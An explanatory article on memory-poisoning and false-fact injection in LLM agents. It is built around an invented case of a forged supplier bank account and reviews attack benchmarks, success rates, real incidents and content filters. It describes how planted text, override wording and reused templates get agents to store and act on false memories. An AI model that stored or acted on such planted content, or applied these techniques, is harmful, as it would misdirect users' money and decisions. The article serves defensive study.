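# Defending a language model's memory against false facts planted through prompts

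## What is a language model's memory, and what does it mean to plant a false fact in it?

A language model takes in text and produces more text, and by itself it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers who use language models to build assistants and agents (assistants that can also act, for instance by sending an email or paying an invoice) therefore often add a persistent memory. This is information that the system stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions. Anyone whose text reaches such a system can try to influence what it stores. Memory poisoning means causing a system to store false or harmful content that affects its later behaviour. False-fact injection is memory poisoning with a false statement that contains no instruction.

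This invented example is used throughout. A small firm has an assistant that helps with its bookkeeping. The assistant has read in the firm's accounting system that the supplier Harrow Timber takes payment into an account ending 4417. It later reads a document, perhaps an invoice attached to an email, that gives an account ending 9052 instead. Suppliers do change banks, so the new number could be genuine. In this example it belongs to a thief, but nothing in the document shows that.

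### Weights, context and persistent memory

A model can draw facts from its weights, its context, and its persistent memory. The weights are numbers set during training, and they hold the model's general knowledge, such as the capital of France. Sending the model a document does not change them. The context is the text the model can read while it writes an answer: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of any tools. The number 9052 enters the context when the assistant opens the document and leaves it when the session ends. Persistent memory holds information that is kept after the session. The concern here is facts that enter through the context and end up in persistent memory.

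Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in their survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*. They separate parametric memory, which is stored in the model's weights, from what they call token-level memory, which consists of discrete units outside the model that people and programs can read, edit and delete. They also describe latent memory, which is held in the model's internal numerical states, but report that token-level memory is the most common form. A defence that compares one claim with another needs entries it can read, like those in token-level memory.

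A longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) improves recall within a session, but it is not a persistent memory because the system does not automatically keep the contents or retrieve them later (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). Memory also differs from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in a separately maintained document collection before it answers. A memory grows out of the system's own interactions, although Hu and colleagues concede that the boundary has blurred.

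Those interactions can include text that the user didn't write. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page for the company's assistant, lists possible sources, which vary by plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, where much of the text comes from other people.

### From reading to use

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as a triple (*S*, *W*, *R*) of a store, a write function and a retrieval function. *W* takes the current context and produces an update to the store. *R* takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. A fact passes through five steps in such a system: reading, extraction, storage, retrieval and use. *W* covers extraction and storage.

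The model reads the document about Harrow Timber in the same context as the bookkeeper's request, the output of other tools and any older memories the system has retrieved. It processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Dash and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from once the sources share a context.

**Extraction.** Some systems archive raw messages with a timestamp, while others have a language model write summaries or extract structured facts (*Memory in the LLM Era*, 2026). In Mem0, an open-source memory layer, a language model receives the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation, and returns a list of short candidate facts (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025).

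Extraction can change what a statement claims. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, fed tentative remarks to Mem0 and to LangMem, another memory product. When a remark said that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, Mem0 recorded Alice's clearance as "admin". Both products turned all ten tentative remarks into confident standalone facts, while a control store that kept each message word for word did this to none. If a document says that Harrow Timber has "apparently" moved its account, the stored entry may omit "apparently".

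To store a candidate fact, Mem0 as published fetches the ten most similar stored memories, and a language model picks one of four operations: add the fact as new, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. Deletion makes sense when a user has moved house. In the Harrow Timber example, it could delete the true number, 4417, and leave the false one, 9052, because the older memory is removed when a newer fact contradicts it. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found that a later release, Mem0 2.0.11, no longer chooses among these operations when it stores a fact, in which case both numbers would stay, but neither design establishes which number is true.

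Systems differ in when they retrieve memories. HERMES, one of two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, places a snapshot of its persistent memory in the system prompt at the start of each session, so a stored false fact is in the context even if no one asks about it. The other agent, OpenClaw, retrieves memories only when it calls a search tool.

The system adds the retrieved entries to the model's context along with the new request. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay Harrow Timber's latest invoice, the model fills in the account number from whatever *R* returned.

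### Flat and graph memory

How *R* finds an entry depends on how *S* is organised. A flat memory is a collection of separate text entries with no recorded links between them, even when two entries are about the same thing. The system typically converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the query in the same way and returns the entries with the closest embeddings. Hu and colleagues consider simplicity an advantage of flat memory, since adding and removing entries takes little work and a search needs no fixed structure.

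This is a serious weakness when facts conflict. A question about Harrow Timber's account number includes the supplier's name but not the number, so the entries with 4417 and 9052 match it about equally well. Murshed measured the effect on data with no planted facts, using 468 facts about real people and organisations that had changed over time, such as an athlete's team. Plain similarity search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of the queries.

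A model can answer wrongly even when the first result it retrieves is correct. Murshed compared two set-ups that returned the same top entry for every query, almost always the current one, but one set-up also returned older versions further down the list. The model qwen2.5:14b answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. Showing the year beside each statement eliminated the difference. Dates would probably help less against a planted fact, because the false statement tends to be the newer one.

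A graph memory stores entities as nodes and joins them by labelled relations. Each link is a triple, for example (Harrow Timber, payment account, ending 4417). The entity a claim is about is its anchor, so the system stores and finds this claim through Harrow Timber. Before creating a node for a new entity, the graph version of Mem0 looks for an existing node that closely resembles it, so that mentions of one supplier attach to the same node. To answer a question, it identifies the entities mentioned, finds their nodes and follows the relations leading in and out. It also compares the whole question with the text of each triple.

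In principle this makes a conflict easy to find, because both account numbers are attached to the same anchor by the same relation, but the system may not resolve it. Chhikara and colleagues have a language model mark an outdated relation as invalid while keeping it in storage. Graphiti, another graph memory, works similarly, but Murshed found that although it marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as invalid, its default search ignored the marks. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that exploits unresolved conflicts of this kind. The attacker adds a false relation under the same anchor as the true one, with a relation name that the system treats as equivalent, and the model that writes the answer has to choose between the two values.

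### What a system stores, and through which channel

A memory of any layout can hold more than facts. Dash and colleagues distinguish factual memory, which holds statements about the user or the world, such as the account number, from experience memory, which records what the agent did before and how it turned out. A note that last month's timber invoice went through without a query is an example of experience memory. Procedural memory holds reusable steps, such as the firm's routine for paying a supplier, and Dash and colleagues rate it a higher-impact target because its contents directly govern what the agent does. The thief in the example doesn't need to change the payment routine, because a sound routine will still pick up the wrong number from factual memory.

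Dash and colleagues identify four channels by which content reaches long-term memory, which they distinguish by what triggers the write and what determines the stored content.

| Channel | What sets off the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to save something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any incoming content, which the agent weighs against the policy | The model's judgement of what fits the policy |
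| Compaction of a long history | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A new workflow, an error overcome, a user's correction or a completed task | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

An explicit instruction leads to a direct write, in which the agent stores what the text tells it to store. The remaining channels involve inferred writes, in which the model decides what to keep. A false fact with no instruction attached has to enter memory through an inferred write, unless the user asks the assistant to save it. An assistant with a loose policy of saving important information could save the bank details in the Harrow Timber document, since a supplier's bank details are important. Or the assistant might fill its context window while processing a long run of invoices and compress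 the session into a few lines, one of which gives the account as ending 9052.

ChatGPT has moved towards inferred writes, which save information without a user's request. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first memory feature, released in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as a request to remember a coming trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats without any such request, and in June 2026 it began to roll out a memory architecture built on that process. This saves users from dictating notes, but it also means that information can be written to memory without anyone intending it.

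### Injected instructions and injected facts

Prompt injection is the placing of text in a model's input so that the model follows an outsider's instructions. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compares an example of it with an injected fact. The injected instruction tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and print the opening of its system prompt. The injected fact is a short, ordinary exchange in which an assistant tells a user that they have 15 playlists on Spotify, when they actually have 20. A filter can recognize the instruction by its form, because it is an order addressed to the model. The statement about playlists looks like ordinary conversation, so a filter would need to already have the correct number to detect the error.

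Memory poisoning can use either sort of text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email containing instructions that misrepresent a user's preference, so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an address in the email. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but if the agent stores the false preference, it may apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context.

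The Harrow Timber document contains no instructions for the assistant. The bookkeeper requests the payment, the assistant follows the firm's usual steps, and the money goes to the wrong place because one value in memory is wrong. Defences that stop outsiders from taking control of an agent do little here, because no outsider takes control. Agents differ greatly in how often they store a statement like this.

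### What persistence changes

Karunanidhi notes that an attack on a system without persistent memory can affect only a single request. The false account number could misdirect a payment only while the document was in the context. With memory, text that has no effect when it arrives can still have one later if the system stores and retrieves it. Dash and colleagues similarly note that an attacker using ordinary prompt injection must get the text into the context every time, but needs only one successful write to poison memory.

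Suppose the document arrives in March and the next timber invoice falls due in June. The bookkeeper then types an innocent request, and a filter that inspects it will find nothing wrong. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about question answering, where the manipulated content comes from memory rather than from the later prompt.

Lin and colleagues add that a cluster of slightly biased memories can shift an agent's behaviour well before a safety filter would flag any single entry. They also say that contamination can spread between agents through shared stores and messages. If the firm's purchasing assistant reads from the same store as the bookkeeping assistant, it too can retrieve 9052.

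The delay gives the defender a second chance. Karunanidhi observes that a system with memory can intervene when it writes an item and again when it retrieves one, so the firm could run a write-time check in March and a read-time check in June, comparing the claim with the 4417 entry both times. That entry is a trusted node, meaning a stored entry whose value comes from a source the defender relies on, here the accounting system. A new claim that gives the same anchor and relation an incompatible value is a mismatch. The firm can detect a mismatch without judging the document's wording, but a mismatch would also occur if Harrow Timber had changed banks.

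## How do false facts get into memory, and how often does it work?

To plant a false account number in the bookkeeping assistant's memory, someone has to get the assistant to process text they supply. The access they need depends on who they are. Whether the attempt works depends largely on how the assistant selects what to store.

### Who the attacker may be

An attacker needs the least access when they only write a web page, an email or a shared file and wait for the agent to read it. Dash and colleagues assume that such a person cannot see or edit the memory, change the system prompt or send messages as the user, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) divide these attackers into outsiders, who have only public information such as a company website, and people who work for or with the firm. A contractor or vendor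 knows names, projects and procedures, and so can write a more convincing message. A former employee of Harrow Timber, for example, would know what its invoices look like.

An ordinary user can also be the attacker if users share one memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker only asks questions and reads the answers, but the agent saves these exchanges and may retrieve them when someone else asks something similar. If every user has a separate memory, the attacker first has to get into the victim's account. Dash and colleagues don't study shared memories, so the two papers' success rates apply to different situations.

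A company that wants favourable recommendations can put a link on its website that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a ready-made prompt. The prompt asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. When the visitor clicks the link, the assistant receives this text as if the visitor had typed it. This gives the company an advantage over the author of a document, who cannot send messages in the user's name.

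### How often agents store a plain false statement

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In each case the agent carries out an ordinary task, such as handling email, with material that contains the attacker's text. A separate language model then checks the agent's memory for the planted content or a paraphrase of it. In a later session the user makes a related request, and the researchers check whether the response reflects the planted entry.

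Their "attack success rate" measures only whether the agent stored the planted content. They measure its later influence separately, and only for cases in which the agent had stored it. The table gives both rates as percentages.

| What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the agent to save something | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
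| Sets a command to take effect after a common user reply | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| States a fabricated fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| Presents an invented record of a past success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Leads the agent to save a harmful procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 |
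| Average | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

OpenClaw stored the smallest share of plain fabricated facts (8.33%), while HERMES stored 64.50%. The chance that a false fact both enters memory and affects a later response is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES, calculated by multiplying each storage rate by the rate of later influence.

Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from how they handle memory. Dash and colleagues point to HERMES's more permissive policy on what to save. HERMES also compacts its memory when it reaches 2,200 characters, and an attacker's text can easily help it reach that threshold. Much of the later influence occurs because HERMES, unlike OpenClaw, loads stored memories at the start of every session. Because the agents differ in all these ways at once, the comparison cannot show how much a stricter saving policy would achieve by itself.

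The 8.33% may also slightly understate OpenClaw's vulnerability. In the email, Slack and web browsing cases, the researchers put the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted external data, and a real agent might receive it without that warning. MPBench's fabricated facts are also less plain than an account number. The published example is a statement that re-entering one's credentials at a certain web address is standard procedure, which describes what people should do without commanding it. An account number on an invoice doesn't describe any action, and the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent would be more or less likely to save it.

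### When the text is built to make the model save it

An attacker who controls a document can add wording that pushes the model to store a false fact. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) use a prompt injection to plant a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the planted memory lies dormant until a later conversation makes it relevant. They had one language model propose wordings and another criticise the failures, until they arrived at a template they could reuse with many documents and false memories.

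The test used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. 500 of the memories were about the assistant's conversation, such as a user's preferences or beliefs, and 200 were about actions for an agent to take. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for conversational memories first and action memories second. The storage figures are for assistants that write to memory themselves. The other columns cover later requests related to the planted memory, and the last one counts only cases in which the system had retrieved that memory.

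| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 / 97.0 | 94 / 98 | 42 / 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 91.5 | 92 / 96 | 54 / 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 / 6.5 | 91 / 94 | 69 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 / 67.0 | 90 / 95 | 83 / 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 / 81.0 | 91 / 95 | 78 / 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 / 88.5 | 95 / 95 | 85 / 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unusual in rarely storing the action memories, but when one was already in its context, the model followed it 60% of the time. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all the stages, the attack succeeded on related requests in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational tests and 3.0% to 66.0% of action tests, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of the time. An attacker therefore has to guess roughly what the user will ask about later, which isn't hard if the user is a firm that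 regularly pays its timber supplier.

For some models, the wording of the attack greatly affected how often they stored false memories. When a simpler attack put the false memory in a made-up user review, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the conversational memories, though DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored 79.0%. The surrounding software also affected storage. Every model's storage rate fell when a separate memory manager, in the style of Mem0, decided what to save. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer planted memories in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. This fits the MPBench result, where one model behaved very differently inside two agents.

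Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on live products. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests, so these results show that deployed assistants are vulnerable but don't reliably indicate how often a new attack would work. Without that selection, Claude's result would be hard to reconcile with the table.

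### Systems that store almost everything

Torres and colleagues developed GhostWriter, an attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation. In one scenario, which closely resembles the Harrow Timber case, an email says that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and it later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. They focused on payloads that state false facts or make polite requests, which they found harder to detect than direct orders.

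On average the systems stored about 98% of the planted content, and it altered the agent's behaviour at a rate of about 60%. These averages are limited evidence about current assistants, because Torres and colleagues tested existing memory systems, most of them from research, that they had adapted to act as office assistants, rather than finished products. Most of the systems keep nearly everything they receive, so the 98% is roughly what one would expect when nothing checks a memory before storing it. OpenClaw's rate was only 8.33%, so an agent can be much more selective.

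In GhostWriter, descriptive payloads often corrupted an agent's output or got it to leak information. They were much less successful at getting it to exceed limits the user had set, such as a rule against sending email without review. A false fact seems less able to authorise a forbidden action than to redirect an allowed one, which is enough for the thief in the bookkeeping example.

A high storage rate does not always lead to a high rate of harm. Yang and colleagues placed an instruction in one tool result and tracked its effects on later tasks, using GPT-5.6-Luna and five memory systems. Four of the systems stored at least part of the instruction in more than 97% of runs, and Mem0 did so in 60.75%. Graphiti retrieved planted content in 33.43% of later tasks, compared with 89.84% for A-MEM, a system of linked notes. Graphiti's search returns relations extracted from the stored text, and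 these can omit the planted part. Across the five systems, 7.76% to 21.02% of later tasks showed the behaviour the attacker wanted. Automatically refining the instruction's wording raised that range to 9.31–46.26%.

Yang and colleagues also observed planted content spreading to new entries in all five systems. An agent that retrieves a poisoned memory may act on it and then save a record of the action that repeats the planted content. For example, if the assistant pays 9052 in June, it could save a note that the payment went through, and in July that note would look like confirmation. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries may make an instruction look like an established requirement.

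### What genuine entries change

A new assistant's memory is empty but fills with use. MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues on shared memories, provides the clearest evidence on whether those existing records affect an attack's success. It targets agents that store each query with the reasoning that answered it, and later retrieve similar records as worked examples. In the medical version, a user falsely claims in queries that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. After repeated queries, the memory holds ordinary-looking questions paired with reasoning in which the agent looks up the wrong patient.

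Dong and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the reasoning the attacker intended for 98.2% of the attacker's own queries and 76.8% of the victims' later queries. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for swapped patient numbers to 98.9% for one shopping agent. To see whether genuine use would dilute the attack, the researchers raised the number of harmless queries by other users from 25 to 100. Success on patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but success on swapped medications fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the rate for the shopping agent hardly changed. The researchers think the patient queries may have been so short and similar that the genuine ones crowded out the malicious ones.

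A January 2026 retest, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues), found a much stronger effect. It tested 50 variants of the false claim on health-record agents. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine entries already in memory, success dropped to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

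Six entries probably had more effect than a hundred partly because of what they were about. The harmless queries in Dong and colleagues' main experiments did not mention the victim patient or product, whereas two of the six entries in the retest were correct answers about the victim patient, so they shared the false claim's anchor. But the retest also used a weaker attack, with two planted queries instead of Dong and colleagues' fifteen, and covered only one pair of patients and one question. It ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which favoured short genuine queries over malicious ones that named a second patient.

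The protection also weakened when the agent retrieved more memories at a time. With four planted queries, increasing the number of retrieved memories from three to ten raised the attack's success rate from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27.27% on Llama. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with far more records, would be very hard to attack this way. That seems too optimistic, because the medication attack still worked 88.9% of the time after 100 genuine queries.

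Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer systems when they loaded each memory with about 48 genuine conversations before the attack. The systems stored the planted instruction about as often as before, but they had more material to choose from at retrieval. The share of later tasks affected fell to at most 5.32%, and to zero for Letta, a system with several levels of memory. An attack with a low success rate per task can still reach many users, though. With Memora, which links extracted facts to the original episodes, the attack succeeded on at least one task in 45.16% of runs.

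This suggests that having 4417 on file gives the bookkeeping assistant some protection. It is unlikely to be enough, because the genuine entry would compete with the false one but might not keep it out of the context.

### Harmful memories without one obvious falsehood

Most of these attacks place a recognisable false claim in memory, but true claims can also mislead a system. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,016 scenarios. Some scenarios changed only which genuine experiences the system kept, or the order in which it combined them into lasting memories, and both changes could lead to undesirable behaviour. For example, if the firm phones its suppliers before some payments but the memory keeps only the occasions when nobody phoned, the assistant might conclude that phoning is unnecessary, even though every record is accurate. Pan and colleagues made these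 changes themselves under controlled conditions, so their work does not establish how often an outsider could make them.

An attacker can also spread a false fact over several records. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares single corrupted records with sets of records that each look harmless and mislead only when the system retrieves them together. Across 1,227 cases and ten model families, basic checks when records were saved greatly reduced the single-record attacks but did not reliably stop the combined ones.

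### What has happened outside the laboratory

All the success rates so far come from researchers attacking systems in tests. Evidence of real misuse is thinner and mostly shows attempts. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that its researchers had reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found over 50 distinct prompts written to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries. They typically sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and instructed the assistant to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some also included whole passages of marketing copy.

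Every case involved a real business rather than criminals. Some of the companies offered health or financial services, where a biased recommendation could do serious damage. Microsoft traced the trend to free plugins for website owners, marketed as a way to improve their chances of appearing in AI answers. It did not publish a success rate, but said that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

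TrapDoor, a more plainly criminal campaign that came to light in May 2026, distributed malicious software packages to developers. The Hacker News (2026) dates its earliest activity to May 22. According to Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026), the packages planted altered versions of the project files that configure AI coding assistants. These files act as persistent memory because an assistant rereads them in each new session. But here malicious software changed the files, so the attackers did not need to persuade a model to save anything.

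TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a possible attack, not an actual incident. According to the security company Forcepoint, hidden text on a web page could become a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks.

None of the observed cases is a false-fact injection in the strict sense. The prompts that Microsoft found all told the assistant to remember something, and TrapDoor tampered with files directly. This is only weak evidence that nobody plants plain false facts, because such attacks would be harder to notice. For example, Microsoft advises security teams to look for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but an invoice with the wrong account number would contain no such words.

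## Can a filter recognise a false fact from its wording?

Searching for words such as "remember", as Microsoft advises, is a simple form of content filtering. A content filter decides whether to let a piece of text through based on the text alone. Dash and colleagues tested whether filters against prompt injection also protect memory, and found that they only partly do. Many people assume that these filters protect memory because injected instructions and planted facts both arrive in the text an agent reads.

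### What injection filters look for

Injection filters check for signs that someone is trying to give the model orders. These include commands to ignore earlier instructions, fake system messages, attempts to assign the model a new role, text hidden by unusual encoding, and strings that would send data to an outsider. For attacks on memory, filters also check for requests to save something and words such as "always" that give a statement lasting effect.

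A more flexible filter uses a language model as a guard. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts an ordinary model to find injected instructions and remove them before the agent reads the text. The guard can also compare the text with the user's request, so it may catch a politely worded instruction unrelated to the task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 attacks on agents with tools for banking, travel and office work, GPT-4.1 as the guard missed 0.13% of contaminated inputs and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 54.53% to zero.

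The Harrow Timber invoice has none of these signs, and its false account number fits the user's task, since an invoice should include the account to pay.

### A filter that caught injections but no false facts

Karunanidhi measured how a filter that does well against injections handles statements like this. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past chats, with the evidence for each question placed among about 50 sessions. It ran on Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi helps to build. Aegis stored each exchange between user and assistant as a separate memory. For each question, it retrieved the 15 best matches, and a language model answered from those.

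To poison the memory, Karunanidhi gave another model 120 of the questions with their true answers. For each question, the model wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short, ordinary-sounding exchanges that asserted it. The exchanges reused the question's key words to compete with the genuine evidence at retrieval. The model wrote them in a single pass, and nobody tested or improved them.

The resulting 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the corpus, yet accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory ranked first for every question, and false memories filled 20% of the retrieved context, as one would expect if all three exchanges usually ranked in the top 15. Karunanidhi attributes only part of the drop in accuracy to the model adopting the false answer.

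All of these memories had passed through a four-stage filter. The table shows what each stage adds, in percentages. Direct injections are commands addressed to the model, and indirect ones are embedded in content that an agent reads. The last column covers NotInject, a set of harmless sentences that contain words common in injections.

| Stages in use | What the added stage looks for | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
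|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excessive length, deep nesting, faulty encoding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1–2 | Passwords, access keys, card numbers, personal data | 0.0 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 | Known patterns of commands, role changes and data theft | 14.4 | 62.0 | 1.5 |
| 1–4 | Anything a language model judges to be an injection | 74.1 | 83.2 | 3.5 |

The full filter caught 83.2% of indirect injections and refused none of the 360 false memories. Its false positive rate was 3.5% on NotInject and at most 0.1% on two sets of more ordinary text. Karunanidhi's abstract reports the 83.2% with a false positive rate of 1.5%, but that is the rate for the first three stages alone, which caught only 62.0% of indirect injections. The stage that looks for secrets made all of those catches, because the attacks happened to contain strings that looked like credentials, and the injection rules in stage 3 added none.

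The filter missed the false memories even though its most capable stage, the language model in stage 4, examines anything that arrives through an untrusted channel, as they did. This result covers only one filter, Aegis. Karunanidhi compared ten configurations on injections, including a plain language-model judge that caught 93.2% of the indirect ones, but reports the false-memory test only for Aegis. The experiment also wrote the false exchanges straight into memory, so it measures how much damage they do once they are there but not how often an agent would save them.

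### Four detectors on MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested a wider range of detectors on MPBench and grouped attacks by how much evidence of an attack the text contains. Strong-signal attacks have explicit markers, such as a command to save something, a command to act once the user replies, or conspicuous repetition. Weak-signal attacks, which lack such markers, consist of fabricated facts, invented records of past successes, and task logs that lead the agent to save a harmful procedure.

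Dash and colleagues tested four detectors as published, then retrained or adapted three of them on memory-poisoning data. PIGuard is a small classifier that labels text as an injection or not. DataFilter and CommandSans are meant to remove injected instructions. PromptArmor used Llama 3.1 70B as its guard in these tests. The table gives percentages.

| Detector | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
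|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| DataFilter | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| CommandSans | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| PromptArmor | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

In their published form, all the detectors did much worse on weak-signal attacks. DataFilter and CommandSans flagged these attacks less often than harmless texts, so their detections are no evidence that they can tell the two apart. PromptArmor could distinguish them to some extent, flagging 42.50% of the attacks and only 1% of harmless texts.

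Retraining raised PIGuard's overall detection rate from 38.33% to 47.67% and CommandSans's from 52.33% to 61%, while PromptArmor's fell from 67.67% to 61.6%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, which is roughly right, but the overall figures don't show some of the progress. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks more than doubled, and CommandSans caught more of them while raising far fewer false alarms. After retraining, all three detectors caught between 42% and 47% of weak-signal attacks, so many of these attacks must contain something a detector can recognise.

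A better guard model might also raise these rates. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, PromptArmor missed 15.74% of contaminated inputs with GPT-3.5 as the guard and well under 1% with newer models. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so a newer guard model could probably exceed PromptArmor's 42.50%.

*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in tests of PIGuard on three agent benchmarks. PIGuard lowered the success rate of direct overrides by 27 to 36 percentage points, but lowered that of an adapted version of sleeper memory poisoning by only 7 to 8. Timing may partly explain the difference, because the defences in these tests act when the agent retrieves an entry, and by then the wording that pushed the model to save it may be gone.

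Pan and colleagues tested simple filters on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where their attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time on average. A keyword filter made no difference, sanitising the memories lowered the rate by 0.3 percentage points, and a language-model judge lowered it by 1.3. Some of the attacks only reorder or select genuine records, which no filter on wording could be expected to detect. But the judge did no better on fabricated records, where success fell from 66.2% to 65.3%.

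### The argument that text alone cannot settle truth

Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because a filter cannot tell from the text alone whether a claim is false.

1. A content filter's verdict depends only on the text it examines and on whatever rules or knowledge its makers built into it.
2. Whether Harrow Timber's account ends in 9052 depends on the supplier's bank, and an honest invoice and a forged one can state the number in exactly the same words.
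3. Nothing built into the filter records which account Harrow Timber holds.
4. The filter must therefore treat the honest and the forged invoice alike, and it will be wrong about one of them.

The first premise is close to a definition, because a filter that looks up the supplier in the accounting system is no longer judging the text alone. The second premise is hard to deny for a fact like an account number, since a forger can copy a genuine invoice and change four digits.

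The third premise doesn't always hold. A filter built on a language model could reject the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, because the model's weights contain the right answer. But this check relies on knowledge from outside the text, and an assistant's memory mostly holds things that no model learned in training, such as a user's playlists or a supplier's bank details. Karunanidhi points out that a filter that already contained the right number of playlists would make the memory unnecessary.

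If the premises hold, no filter can be right about every such statement, but a filter may still do better than guessing. A filter's recall is the share of false statements it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of true statements it flags. If true and false statements use the same wordings in the same proportions, these two shares are equal for every filter, so one that flags 40% of the false statements also flags 40% of the true ones. If false statements tend to be worded differently, which experiments would have to establish, a filter can use the difference.

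### Do false statements leave traces?

Fake news researchers have had some success detecting human lies from writing style. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that this works much less well on text written by a language model, because the model's style stays the same whether or not its claims are true. Their detector, trained on examples of each attack, distinguished articles with false machine-written additions from those with true ones 71% of the time. When the attack added or removed two negations in a genuine article, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. The models are old, but the negation test closely matches the invoice example, where nearly everything is genuine and one small change makes it false.

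A detector can also misjudge true text because of its style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake-news detectors classified real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. This would be a serious problem for a memory filter, because many memory systems use a language model to rewrite everything they store. High scores on a fake-news dataset are weak evidence that a detector works, because a classifier can succeed by picking up quirks of the data, which is called shortcut learning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a popular dataset for this problem. Simple models that count words and short phrases score in the high nineties on it, even though, as the audit notes, the form of a text doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

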